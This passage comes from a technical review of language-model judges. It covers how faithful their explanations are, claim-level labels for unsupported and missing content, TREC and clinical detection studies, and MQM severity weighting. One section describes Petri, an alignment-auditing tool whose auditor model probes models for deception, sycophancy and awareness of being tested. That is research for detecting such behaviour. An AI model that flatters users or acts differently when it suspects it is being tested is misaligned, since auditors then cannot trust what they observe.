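Since only the labels changed, they must have caused the shift. If a judge then praised the chosen summary for its clarity or completeness, its explanation left out the labels' influence. Tapwal and colleagues measured how explanations changed on pairs where the verdict stayed the same, but did not count how often explanations left out this influence. One measure used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to test whether an explanation resembled a description of the summary that the label favoured. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral averaged about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three judges stayed at or below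 0.10.

The other measure, the distance between explanations written with and without labels, is harder to interpret. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would mean that the embeddings pointed in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two explanations of the same summaries. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its tables about which summary the swapped labels favoured, and the results have no confidence intervals. The large shifts in verdicts are much better evidence than the measurements of the explanations.

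The study also tested a method that makes the judge collect evidence before it states a preference. The judge writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, scores the summaries using only those notes, and adds up the scores. With this method, the labels shifted the choice by at most one percentage point, but the judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. That is reasonable for equivalent summaries, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also seem unaffected by labels, so the method needs testing on pairs where one summary is better.

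Telling the judge to consider four criteria before deciding did not stop the labels from influencing it, and the correct labels shifted its choices more than they did with the basic prompt. The published prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have written nothing about the criteria before it chose.

Even an explanation that fully supports its verdict doesn't show that the verdict is right. In seven of the eight settings Zhang and colleagues tested, a second model rated explanations as supporting the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict first. This is expected because the judge then writes the explanation to fit a choice it has already made, which it can also do when the verdict is wrong.

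A model's stated reasons can also change while its verdict stays the same. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning changed the ethical framework a model named as the basis for its verdict more often than the verdict itself. The models were making moral judgments rather than evaluating another system's output, but the result is further grounds for not treating a stated reason as the cause of a verdict.

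### Explanations linked to evidence

A reader can check a verdict without knowing what caused it, as long as the explanation points to evidence that settles the question. If the judge quotes "ten days" from the answer and "seven days" from the source, the reader can find both phrases and see that they conflict.

Petri, an open-source tool for alignment audits, links explanations to evidence in this way. It checks language models for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic released the tool in October 2025, and Meridian Labs and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute now collaborate on it. An auditor model starts from a short scenario and plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, by default for up to 30 turns. A judge model then reads the transcript.

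According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites specific messages. There are 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being tested. The log viewer links each explanation to the messages it cites, so a researcher who doubts a 7 for sycophancy can check the evidence. A judge can therefore give checkable explanations with numeric scores as well as with categorical verdicts.

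A link to a transcript message can show that the model flattered the user, but not why the score should be 7 rather than 5. An earlier documentation page, Petri's *Scorer*, advises users who write their own dimensions to compare a sample of scores with the transcripts by hand, because the judge may interpret a dimension differently than they intended. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judge models from different companies scored every transcript. Comparing their scores can reveal disagreements, but not mistakes that all three make.

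Citations are also more useful when a judge reports an error than when it passes an answer. One quotation can prove that an answer contains an error, but to check a pass for faithfulness, a reader has to compare every claim with the source, even if the judge has cited several correct ones. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the text, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the verdict.

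### Explanations as material for error analysis

Developers who use explanations to decide what to fix need those explanations to identify the right fault. Suppose a judge correctly fails the medication answer for faithfulness but explains that the dose is wrong, when the actual error is in the duration. The verdict counts as accurate, but the developer will look for a problem with doses. Verdict accuracy does not capture this mistake, so an evaluator also has to compare the faults the judge gives with those that people find.

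*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a similar test. For cases where the judge picked the better of two answers, the test checks whether its explanation identifies a specific, substantive difference between them, such as a factual error or missing information. A general statement that one answer is "more accurate" fails. Developers need explanations that identify specific differences to group them by type of error.

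Some explanations may also be missing. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges that had to give a reason for every verdict did so 98.7% of the time when they assessed each criterion in a separate call. When they assessed five criteria together, the average fell to 90.0%, and one judge gave reasons only 75.6% of the time. If the judge skips explanations mainly on difficult items, the developer's sample of explanations will underrepresent those items.

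None of these studies tests whether explanations help people catch wrong verdicts. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers the same verdicts with and without explanations and counting the mistakes they catch. An explanation that points to the evidence could help, but a persuasive defence of a wrong verdict could make reviewers less likely to question it.

### A vague explanation and one a reader can check

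In the medication example, either of these explanations could accompany the same correct fail for faithfulness:

- **Vague:** The answer broadly follows the source but contains inaccurate treatment details that could affect the patient.
- **Checkable:** The answer says "for ten days", but the source says "for seven days". The answer also says "avoid alcohol", and the source does not mention alcohol.

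The vague explanation is true, but the pharmacist still has to compare the two texts from the beginning, as with a bare score. With the other explanation, the pharmacist can go straight to the duration, where the conflict is obvious. Checking the point about alcohol takes slightly longer, because the pharmacist has to read the whole source to confirm that alcohol never comes up.

Specific explanations are even more useful when the judge is wrong. If the explanation had wrongly quoted "10 mg" from the answer, the pharmacist could have rejected it at a glance, whereas "inaccurate treatment details" contains no specific claim to refute. A prompt can ask for the relevant words from the answer, then the relevant words from the source, then a sentence comparing them, all before the verdict. The conflicting durations are then already in the judge's context when it generates the verdict.

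## Labels for unsupported, contradicted and missing content

A judge can quote an invented instruction from the answer, but an omitted one isn't there to quote. To find both kinds of fault, the judge has to search the answer for invented instructions and go through a list of what the answer should contain to find omissions.

### Checking claims and checking for required content

To find unsupported and contradicted content, the judge splits the answer into claims, each stating one fact or instruction that could be right or wrong by itself. It then compares each claim with the source and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim counts as supported if the source states or implies it.

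To find missing content, the judge needs a list of required items, which can come from the source, a reference answer or an expert. It checks the answer for each item, accepting paraphrases, and labels an item missing if the answer doesn't address it.

Each search has its own measure:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

content recall = required items that the answer conveys correctly / all required items

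On the medication example, the claim check gives these results:

| Claim in the answer | What the source says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 mg | 5 mg | Supported |
| Take it twice daily | Twice daily | Supported |
| Take it for ten days | Seven days | Contradicted |
| Avoid alcohol | Nothing | Unsupported |

The content check starts from the source's four instructions:

| Required item | What the answer says | Result |
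|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 5 mg | Conveyed |
| Twice daily | Twice daily | Conveyed |
| Seven days | Ten days | Not conveyed, already labelled as contradicted |
| With food | Nothing | Missing |

Claim precision and content recall are both 2/4, or 50%. The wrong duration lowers both, because the answer gives a false duration and fails to give the true one. The record should label this mistake only once, because labeling it twice would count the answer's three faults as four.

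The percentages also depend on how finely the judge splits the text. If it treats "5 mg twice daily" as one claim, claim precision falls to 1/3, although the answer hasn't changed. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore split both systems' answers by the same rule.

### Answers that invent and answers that omit

If one system gives all four instructions correctly and adds four invented ones, its claim precision is 50% and its content recall is 100%. Another system writes only "Take 5 mg twice daily", which has a claim precision of 100% and a content recall of 50%. Both systems have an F1 of 0.67 (twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum).

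A system that adds unsupported content needs to be kept closer to the source, while one that leaves content out needs to be made more thorough. Telling the second system to leave out uncertain content could make its answers worse.

Adding unsupported and contradicted claims together also loses information. Medical studies often call both hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations in discharge instructions written by Llama-3.1-8B. They used two automatic detectors, MedCat and MedAlign, to find suspect content and had the model revise it. They also trained the model to prefer the revised versions. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each text then counted the errors by type. The table combines the nine kinds of unsupported content they recorded.

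| Version | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revised with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revised with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on MedCat revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The trained model nearly halved the total but made as many contradictory statements as before. Revision with MedCat removed nearly all the contradictions, but unsupported content rose slightly. Because these counts are small, the individual differences are uncertain. The total also excludes omissions, so a model could lower it by writing less.

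### Borderline cases

The rubric has to specify which sources can support a claim, because a claim can be true but absent from the source the system was given. If the system's task is to pass on that source, "avoid alcohol" is unsupported when the source doesn't say it, even if it is good advice. Other tasks allow general knowledge. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as claims "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge", so a judge using that definition could accept the advice about alcohol.

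**Reasonable inference.** If the source says "5 mg twice daily", an answer that says "10 mg a day" is supported because the total is the same. "Take it with breakfast and dinner" fits the source but adds to it, because the patient could choose other meals. A workable rule is to accept a claim if it must be true whenever the source is true. Applied too strictly, this rule rejects good answers, as happened with the question about Oracle's two chief executives. The rubric should therefore give examples of inferences that readers accept.

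A summary has to leave things out, so an absent detail isn't automatically a fault. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries, counts a source sentence as an omission only if it is important and the summary doesn't cover it. The judge scores importance and coverage separately. For the reference labels, GPT-5 decided what was important with the help of a human-written summary.

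Importance is hard to define, however. In one of their datasets, the source documents averaged about 359 sentences and the summaries were a tenth as long. GPT-5 labeled 61% of the source sentences as omissions. That is about 219 important sentences missing from a summary of about 36 sentences, far more than it could have held. A usable definition of importance has to account for the space available.

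**Partly supported.** "Take 5 mg twice daily for ten days" combines two correct instructions with a wrong one. The judge can split it into three claims and label each one. If it must label the whole sentence, it needs a middle category, which doesn't identify the wrong part.

### Graded support at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. One of its tracks covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer that cites them. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that an assessor compares each whole sentence of an answer with the first passage it cites and chooses full support (1 point), partial support (0.5 points) or no support (0 points).

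Weighted precision is the number of points divided by the number of citations assessed, and weighted recall is the number of points divided by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one with no citation. It earns 1.5 points, so its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

Weighted recall does not measure missing content, despite its name. A system that wrote one well-supported sentence would score 1 on both measures, however much it left out. To find omissions, the track uses "nuggets", short facts drawn from relevant documents. Each is either vital to a good answer or merely useful. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully conveys, with no credit for partly conveyed ones.

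If the medication answer cited its source in this track, its single sentence would get partial support and half a point. "Take 5 mg twice daily, and avoid alcohol" would get the same score, even though it has no wrong duration. The scale has no category for contradiction. Its lowest grade is for a passage irrelevant to the sentence, and an assessor would presumably also use it for a passage that flatly contradicts the sentence.

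*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors. On 22 questions, both labelled the same 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing each other's labels.

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient. When it chose "no support", the assessors agreed 76% of the time, but it chose that label for only 39% of the pairs they had marked as unsupported. It called most of the rest of those pairs partly supported.

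The 39% figure probably understates the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o caught, because the assessors were sometimes wrong. Another person relabelled a sample of the disagreements without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of them and with the assessor on 31%. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o's mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same thing and ignoring the end of a sentence.

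On another 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's labels before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The labels may have helped them notice things, or the assessors may have deferred to the model.

GPT-4o was better at ranking systems than at labelling sentences. Its ranking of the 45 submissions correlated strongly with the assessors' ranking (Kendall's tau of at least 0.79). Upadhyay and colleagues also found close agreement on rankings in 2025 when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge.

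Judges were lenient about missing content too. In 2025, people and GPT-4.1 used the same list of nuggets to decide which ones each of 20 submissions had conveyed. People gave an average score of about 0.25 and GPT-4.1 gave about 0.34, scoring every submission higher than people did. If the people were right, the judge gave credit for vital facts that the answers did not fully convey.

### Precision without sensitivity

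For an issue label, the judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms)

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in the reasoning that four models wrote while predicting deaths and making diagnoses from hospital records. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 of o3's judgments. Its precision was 97.22% for hallucination, 97.83% for omission and 100% for incomplete reasoning.

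These figures are good evidence that a flag from this judge deserved attention, but they don't measure missed errors, which do not appear in the formula for precision. For example, 35 correct flags out of 36 give a precision of 97.2% whether the sample contained 40 real errors or 140, but the judge's sensitivity, the share of real errors it flagged, would be 88% in the first case and 25% in the second. To measure sensitivity, the expert has to look for errors in the reasoning that the judge didn't flag, and Wu and colleagues don't report it.

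The judge found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and omissions in 1.7%. Nearly all its flags were correct, so these rates are unlikely to be much too high, but they could be far too low.

### False alarms on clinical notes

Precision was much lower in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, a study of clinical notes by Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026). It examined 40 reference notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of conversations between doctors and patients with notes written by experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and checked whether the note had wrongly left out any of the facts discussed. Three clinicians labelled the same 1,878 sentences and 2,062 facts without seeing the judge's output.

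The judge's precision against these labels was 0.21 for hallucination and 0.56 for omission, and its sensitivity was 0.86 and 0.79. A reviewer then ruled on every disagreement and often sided with the judge. Confirmed hallucinated sentences rose from 44 to 102, and the judge's precision on hallucination rose to 0.52. That precision reached 0.57 after the researchers gave credit for eight flags that identified a real hallucination but named the wrong type.

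That left 75 false alarms. In most of them, the judge flagged accepted ways of summarising a consultation as invented, such as the conventional wording for a normal examination or a paraphrase of what the patient said. Six others came from transcript errors, such as a nonexistent drug dose produced by the transcription software. Hallucinations were also rare, at about 5% of sentences, and when a label is rare, false alarms tend to make up a large share of the sentences flagged.

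In the final figures, the judge correctly flagged about 99 of the 102 hallucinations the reviewer confirmed, a sensitivity of about 97%. This is probably too high, because the reviewer could see the judge's verdicts and looked only at cases where the judge and the clinicians disagreed. Errors that both had missed were never counted.

The clinicians did not apply the hallucination label consistently. When another clinician relabelled ten of the notes, kappa was 0.61 for omission but only 0.41 for hallucination. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect an unsettled definition of hallucination. Adding the accepted conventions to the rubric might remove many false alarms, but Gupta and colleagues did not test a revised judge.

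Planting errors avoids some of these problems, because the researchers know where each one is. Gemini caught an invented normal examination finding in all 40 notes and a deleted detail, such as a dose, in 30 of 36. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, using a narrower version of the check for invented findings, caught none of them. Sensitivity measured with one model may therefore not apply to another.

The study also shows why the record should keep error counts instead of a single yes or no for each note. On 1,446 notes from a commercial product, the judge found at least one hallucination in 86% and at least one omission in 97%, so yes-or-no labels barely distinguished the notes. Error rates per sentence or per fact were a little more informative. A combined rate fell steadily as clinicians' satisfaction ratings rose, although the correlation was only −0.15.

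Human reviewers also overlook omissions. In a small trial with 75 reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians working without flags noticed 50.4% of the omissions in medical summaries. With CARE's flags, they noticed 60.3% themselves, and coverage rose to 79.0% when the omissions CARE flagged were also counted. Reviews took no longer with the flags. This suggests that ordinary human labels are an incomplete reference for missing content, and that a judge's flags can be useful even when some are wrong.

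### Faults missing from the judge's list

A judge with a fixed list of labels can report only the faults on that list. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to questions about the nutritional care of hospital patients in Indonesia. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors using a fixed list. Separately, a dietitian and two nutritionists reviewed 50 answers and could write notes about anything they noticed. They left 53 notes on 37 of the answers.

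In six answers, the experts found a kind of fault that wasn't on the judge's list. Dietitians write a nutrition diagnosis in a set form called PES, which gives the problem, its etiology (cause), and the signs and symptoms that are evidence for it. These answers expanded the S as *solusi*, Indonesian for "solution", and gave a treatment instead of the signs and symptoms. None of the study's automatic measures detected this.

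The experts also found unsupported content in five answers that the judge had not labelled as hallucinated. In three of them, the experts could not check figures against the reference answer, which is weaker evidence of an error. The other two were more serious, and one described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no weight history. GPT-4o-mini gave these answers 4 out of 5 for factuality and 5 out of 5 for safety.

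The judge missed the invented trend because it compared the answer with a reference answer instead of the patient's record. A reference answer is one acceptable response and doesn't list everything that is true of the patient, so a judge needs the record to tell whether extra content is correct or invented. Reference answers can also be wrong. The experts thought the reference was or might have been wrong for three to five of the 50 questions.

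Because the notes were optional, the true counts of both kinds of fault may be higher. An evaluator can look for gaps in the labels by adding an "other" label with room for a description, and by having experts read some answers before they see the labels.

### Why criteria written in advance miss invented content

Criteria written before anyone has seen the answer have a similar weakness. A rubric for the medication task might check for the right dose, frequency, duration and instruction about food. An answer that gets all four right but adds "double the dose if you feel no better" would pass every check and have 100% content recall, even though the added instruction could harm the patient.

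Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured this problem on three medical benchmarks, including the physician-written HealthBench. They took answers from o3 and had another model insert one error into each, independently of the criteria. The model chose from 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a fabricated study or an extra diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80.3% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

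On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often received the same score. The researchers measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. HealthBench reached 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, was close to chance. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numeric thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although the clinicians agreed strongly that they mattered.

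The rubrics worked best when a criterion mentioned the specific fact that the error had changed. Rubric writers could often anticipate a wrong treatment, but they couldn't list every number an answer might get wrong or every claim it might add. General criteria can in principle cover more errors, but the judge then has to rely on its own knowledge. General criteria separated the HealthBench pairs less well than question-specific criteria did (0.54 against 0.61).

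Farrow and colleagues then added criteria that described the 13 error types. The judge detected 90.6% of the fabricated studies and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The test was easier than real use because the criteria named exactly the kinds of error the researchers had planted.

Claim-by-claim checking doesn't require anyone to predict the error. The researchers tested it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally, leaving out errors of omission. A model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and decided whether the evidence supported it. It turned the planted error into a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and judged 87.5% of those claims unsupported. Overall, it caught about 78% of the planted errors.

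It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. In the medication task, the judge has the whole source and doesn't need to search for evidence. For open-ended medical advice, no single text contains everything an answer may rightly include, so a claim can look unsupported only because the search missed the right page.

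## Error types with severity weights

Labels such as "contradicted" and "unsupported" identify the type of error but not how serious it is. In the medication answer, ten days instead of seven could harm the patient, while the advice about alcohol probably wouldn't, yet each would add one to an error count. Evaluators in machine translation, the field with the longest record of typed error labels, address this by giving each error a severity as well as a type.

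### From marked errors to a total

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for assessing translations, came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator compares the translation with its source, marks each faulty span, and gives it a severity and an error type, such as mistranslation or grammar. Some versions let the annotator mark omissions in the source, since the translation has no text to mark. A formula then adds up the penalties for the errors, so a lower total is better.

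The usual weights come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A translation with two major errors, three minor ones and one punctuation error therefore gets

(2 × 5) + (3 × 1) + (1 × 0.1) = 13.1

A translation with thirteen minor errors and nothing worse gets 13, almost the same total. Most patients would prefer this translation if its errors were only clumsy phrases and the other contained two wrong instructions, as might be the case.

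The formula treats a major error as equal to five minor ones and a second error as equal to the first, and error type hardly matters once the annotator has chosen a severity. The main exceptions are punctuation and text too garbled to analyse, which carries a 25-point penalty. Freitag and colleagues also limited annotators to five errors per segment, a short unit of text such as a sentence. The thirteen minor errors must therefore come from at least three segments, and the total penalty for minor errors in one segment can never exceed the penalty for a single major error.

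With a weight of *w* for major errors, the first translation scores 2*w* + 3.1, which equals 13 when *w* is 4.95. At a weight of 3, it scores 9.1 and is clearly the better translation, but at 10, the weight the MQM standard recommends, it scores 23.1 and is clearly the worse one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. They did not measure how much each kind of error harms a reader.

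The exact weights may matter less over many translations. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual penalties with 3, 2 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, agreement with human scores changed by less than half a percentage point on average. Their explanation is that the agreement measures depend mainly on the order of translations, which stays the same as long as worse errors carry larger penalties. The two translations above show that the order of a particular pair can still change.

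### Whether error labels change the ranking

Freitag and colleagues tested whether expert error labels rank systems differently from overall scores. They took translations from the 2020 evaluation campaign of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, in which raters had given overall scores from 0 to 100. For English to German and Chinese to English, professional translators marked MQM errors in the output of ten systems, with some human translators counted as systems. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same output from 0 to 6.

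These are the ranks of six of the ten English-to-German systems:

| System | WMT score | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. It came last in the WMT ranking but ahead of every machine translation under MQM. For Chinese to English, the WMT and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

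But the professionals' overall scores gave nearly the same order as MQM, differing only by one swap between neighbouring systems for English to German and one tie for Chinese to English. So the change from the WMT ranking seems to come mostly from who did the rating, not from the error labels. Counting only major errors also gave almost the same order as the full formula, so most of the extra detail didn't affect the ranking.

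Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still needed to separate systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the professionals' overall scale and further apart on MQM. However, the two scales have different ranges. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap was 29% on the overall scale and 35% on MQM, so MQM separated the two systems only slightly better.

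The labels were more useful for diagnosis. They showed that Tohoku's system was outstanding on accuracy but average on fluency, while eTranslation was excellent on fluency and weaker on accuracy. MQM also often ranked individual segments differently from the professionals' overall scores, with a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

### Language models as MQM annotators

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave four models much the same MQM instructions as human annotators. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and, with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All four were well behind the strongest models of 2026.

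The models sometimes did as well as people on totals. Two people annotated long web texts in 70 language pairs, and agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 pairs, and significantly worse in seven. But 20 of those 25 pairs did not include English, and human agreement was especially low there. In nearly all 70 pairs, every kind of agreement fell below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Because people agreed so little with each other, matching their level of agreement does not show that a model's totals are right.

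The pattern was similar for the number of major errors per text. Most models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Most models did worse than people on the number of minor errors.

The models' labels agreed with human labels less well than their total scores agreed with human totals. The next table gives F1 on an older WMT dataset of English to German and Chinese to English translations. Two labels matched if they overlapped by only one character, but in rows that name a severity or type, they also had to share it.

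| What had to match | Two people | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span only | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Span, major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Span, minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Span, mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Span, omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Span, punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

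The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, the most common error type, but were far below it on punctuation. All four models scored zero on several rare types, such as untranslated text.

Part of the problem was that the models had to give the position of each error by counting characters, and at least 80% of the positions did not match the text they quoted. Almaghout and colleagues recovered the positions by searching for the quoted words, so models doing this task should be prompted to quote each error, and software should find its position.

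A stronger model with a better prompt can match experts at marking error spans. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected error annotations from professional linguists for 600 English-to-Russian translations. One expert's spans matched another's with an F1 of 45.5 out of 100. GPT-5.4 reached 31.3 with a widely used older prompt and 48.7 with detailed instructions and worked examples that several experts had agreed on. Combining three models raised F1 to 52.1. Example quality mattered, since examples from ordinary WMT annotations lowered an earlier model's F1 below its result with no examples. The researchers chose their prompt using results on the same 600 translations, which may have slightly inflated its score.

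GPT-5.4 was still worse than the experts at using errors to rank translations. When the researchers converted its labels to MQM totals, it picked the better of two translations in 67.0% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for an expert. The combination of models reached 69.3%.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared the error spans that language models marked in translated test questions with those marked by a professional, and found a similarly wide gap between models. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55, while the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Only one professional annotated each language, so these scores can't be compared with agreement between humans. The three studies also used different rules for matching spans, so their F1 scores are not comparable.

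### Equal totals from different errors

Suppose a translation of the medication source says ten days instead of seven and uses an awkward phrase for "with food". A person marks the duration as a major mistranslation and the phrase as a minor style error, for a total of 6. A judge misses both errors and wrongly marks "twice daily" as a major mistranslation and a preposition as a minor grammar error, also for a total of 6. The totals match, but the span F1 is zero, and a developer who relies on the judge's labels will try to fix the frequency, which was correct.

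A model's total scores can track human totals even when its error types don't match human labels. This is possible because the formula uses only the number of errors and their severities, as *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) points out. In the paper's tests, Llama 3's totals had a rank correlation of 0.40 with human totals, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. But Llama 3's error types matched human labels much less often, with an F1 of 0.16 against GPT-4o's 0.26. Annotators probably all mark more errors in badly translated passages, even when they mark different ones.

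The reverse can happen too, as with GPT-5.4. If a judge marks the same span as an expert but calls a minor error major, the span counts as a match while the total rises by four points. Researchers who want to use the totals and the labels therefore have to check both.

When the model and human annotators disagree, the model is sometimes right. In one of Wang, Arnoult and Kamran's examples, the translation was "The battery is working", but the Chinese source meant that the battery was in use. GPT-4o marked this as a major accuracy error, while the human annotators did not mark it. With the first prompt, GPT-4o marked 3.3 errors per segment and people marked 1.6, but the researchers judged that many of the additional marks were real but subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled no omissions until the researchers added an example of one.

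### Low agreement between people

Error labels can be just as hard to apply outside translation. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional hotel summaries that language models had written from longer descriptions. Two crowd workers annotated each of 496 summaries, marking faulty spans as incorrect, misleading or non-checkable (the information wasn't in the description).

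| Source description | F1, span and type | F1, span only |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Shorter | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Dividing the first F1 by the second gives the share of matching spans to which the annotators also assigned the same type. This share was about 59% for longer descriptions and 37% for shorter ones. Random choices among three equally common types would agree 33% of the time, so agreement on type for the shorter descriptions was little better than chance.

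The labels may not be the main reason for the low agreement. Only 24% of the annotators passed two attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the marked spans, slightly over half contained no error. Careless annotation may therefore explain the low agreement as much as the difficulty of the task does. Such low agreement also sets a very low standard for judges. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's F1 for span and type was 0.15 against one group of annotators and 0.10 against the other, about the same as the groups' agreement with each other, although it marked nearly twice as many spans as either. Evaluators should check that people can apply the labels before using their agreement as a target for a judge.

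### Where a list of labels comes from

A list of error types can start from a theory of what makes an output good. MQM is a general hierarchy with broad types such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, and each project selects the parts it needs. A list based on theory can include serious errors that haven't occurred yet, but it can also include distinctions that annotators can't make.

Developers can instead read failures and name the errors they find, as Schmidtová and colleagues did for their three labels. Many lists combine the two methods. Freitag and colleagues began with MQM's types and added the label for garbled text after a pilot. They also dropped the "critical" severity because they expected annotators to disagree about the line between major and critical.

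A language model can do much of the reading. In the method that Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, the model first describes each failure without a list of labels, and then sorts the descriptions into types:

1. An existing metric selects the outputs that scored badly.
2. For each one, the model compares the output with the correct answer and describes the most important problem in a sentence or two.
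3. The model goes through the descriptions one at a time and decides whether each fits a type already on the list.
4. If it does, the count for that type rises by one. If not, the model writes a name and definition for a new type.

The researchers described and grouped 297 failures from 12 datasets by hand, then tested the method on them. The best models' descriptions matched the human ones about two-thirds of the time, as judged by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a check on 50 items, strong commercial models agreed with a person about what counted as a match 85% to 90% of the time.

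The grouping was much less reliable. The researchers compared it with the human grouping using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data, where each description reworded one of a few known problems, but only 0.14 on the real failures. Part of this gap must come from the descriptions, since about a third of them had already missed the problem the person saw. The researchers conclude that the reports resemble human ones, but a score of 0.14 is weak support for trusting the counts.

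The lists can still be useful. In the version published in 2026, Chirkova and colleagues used the reports to improve a system that answered questions about dates, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 62% after two rounds of changes. The most common error type in the first report, with 29 cases, was a correct answer that the grading program had rejected. The expected answer was "(A)", and the system had written "(A) 10/15/1924". A list based on a theory of reasoning errors would probably not have included a grading fault.

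The method depends on its first step because models tended to invent problems in correct outputs. When asked for every problem in an output instead of the main one, GPT-4o tended to list three, regardless of the output. The order of the failures may also affect the list of error types, since each new type depends on those already on it. A developer can shuffle the failures, run the method again and keep the types that reappear.

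### Overlapping types and the "other" label

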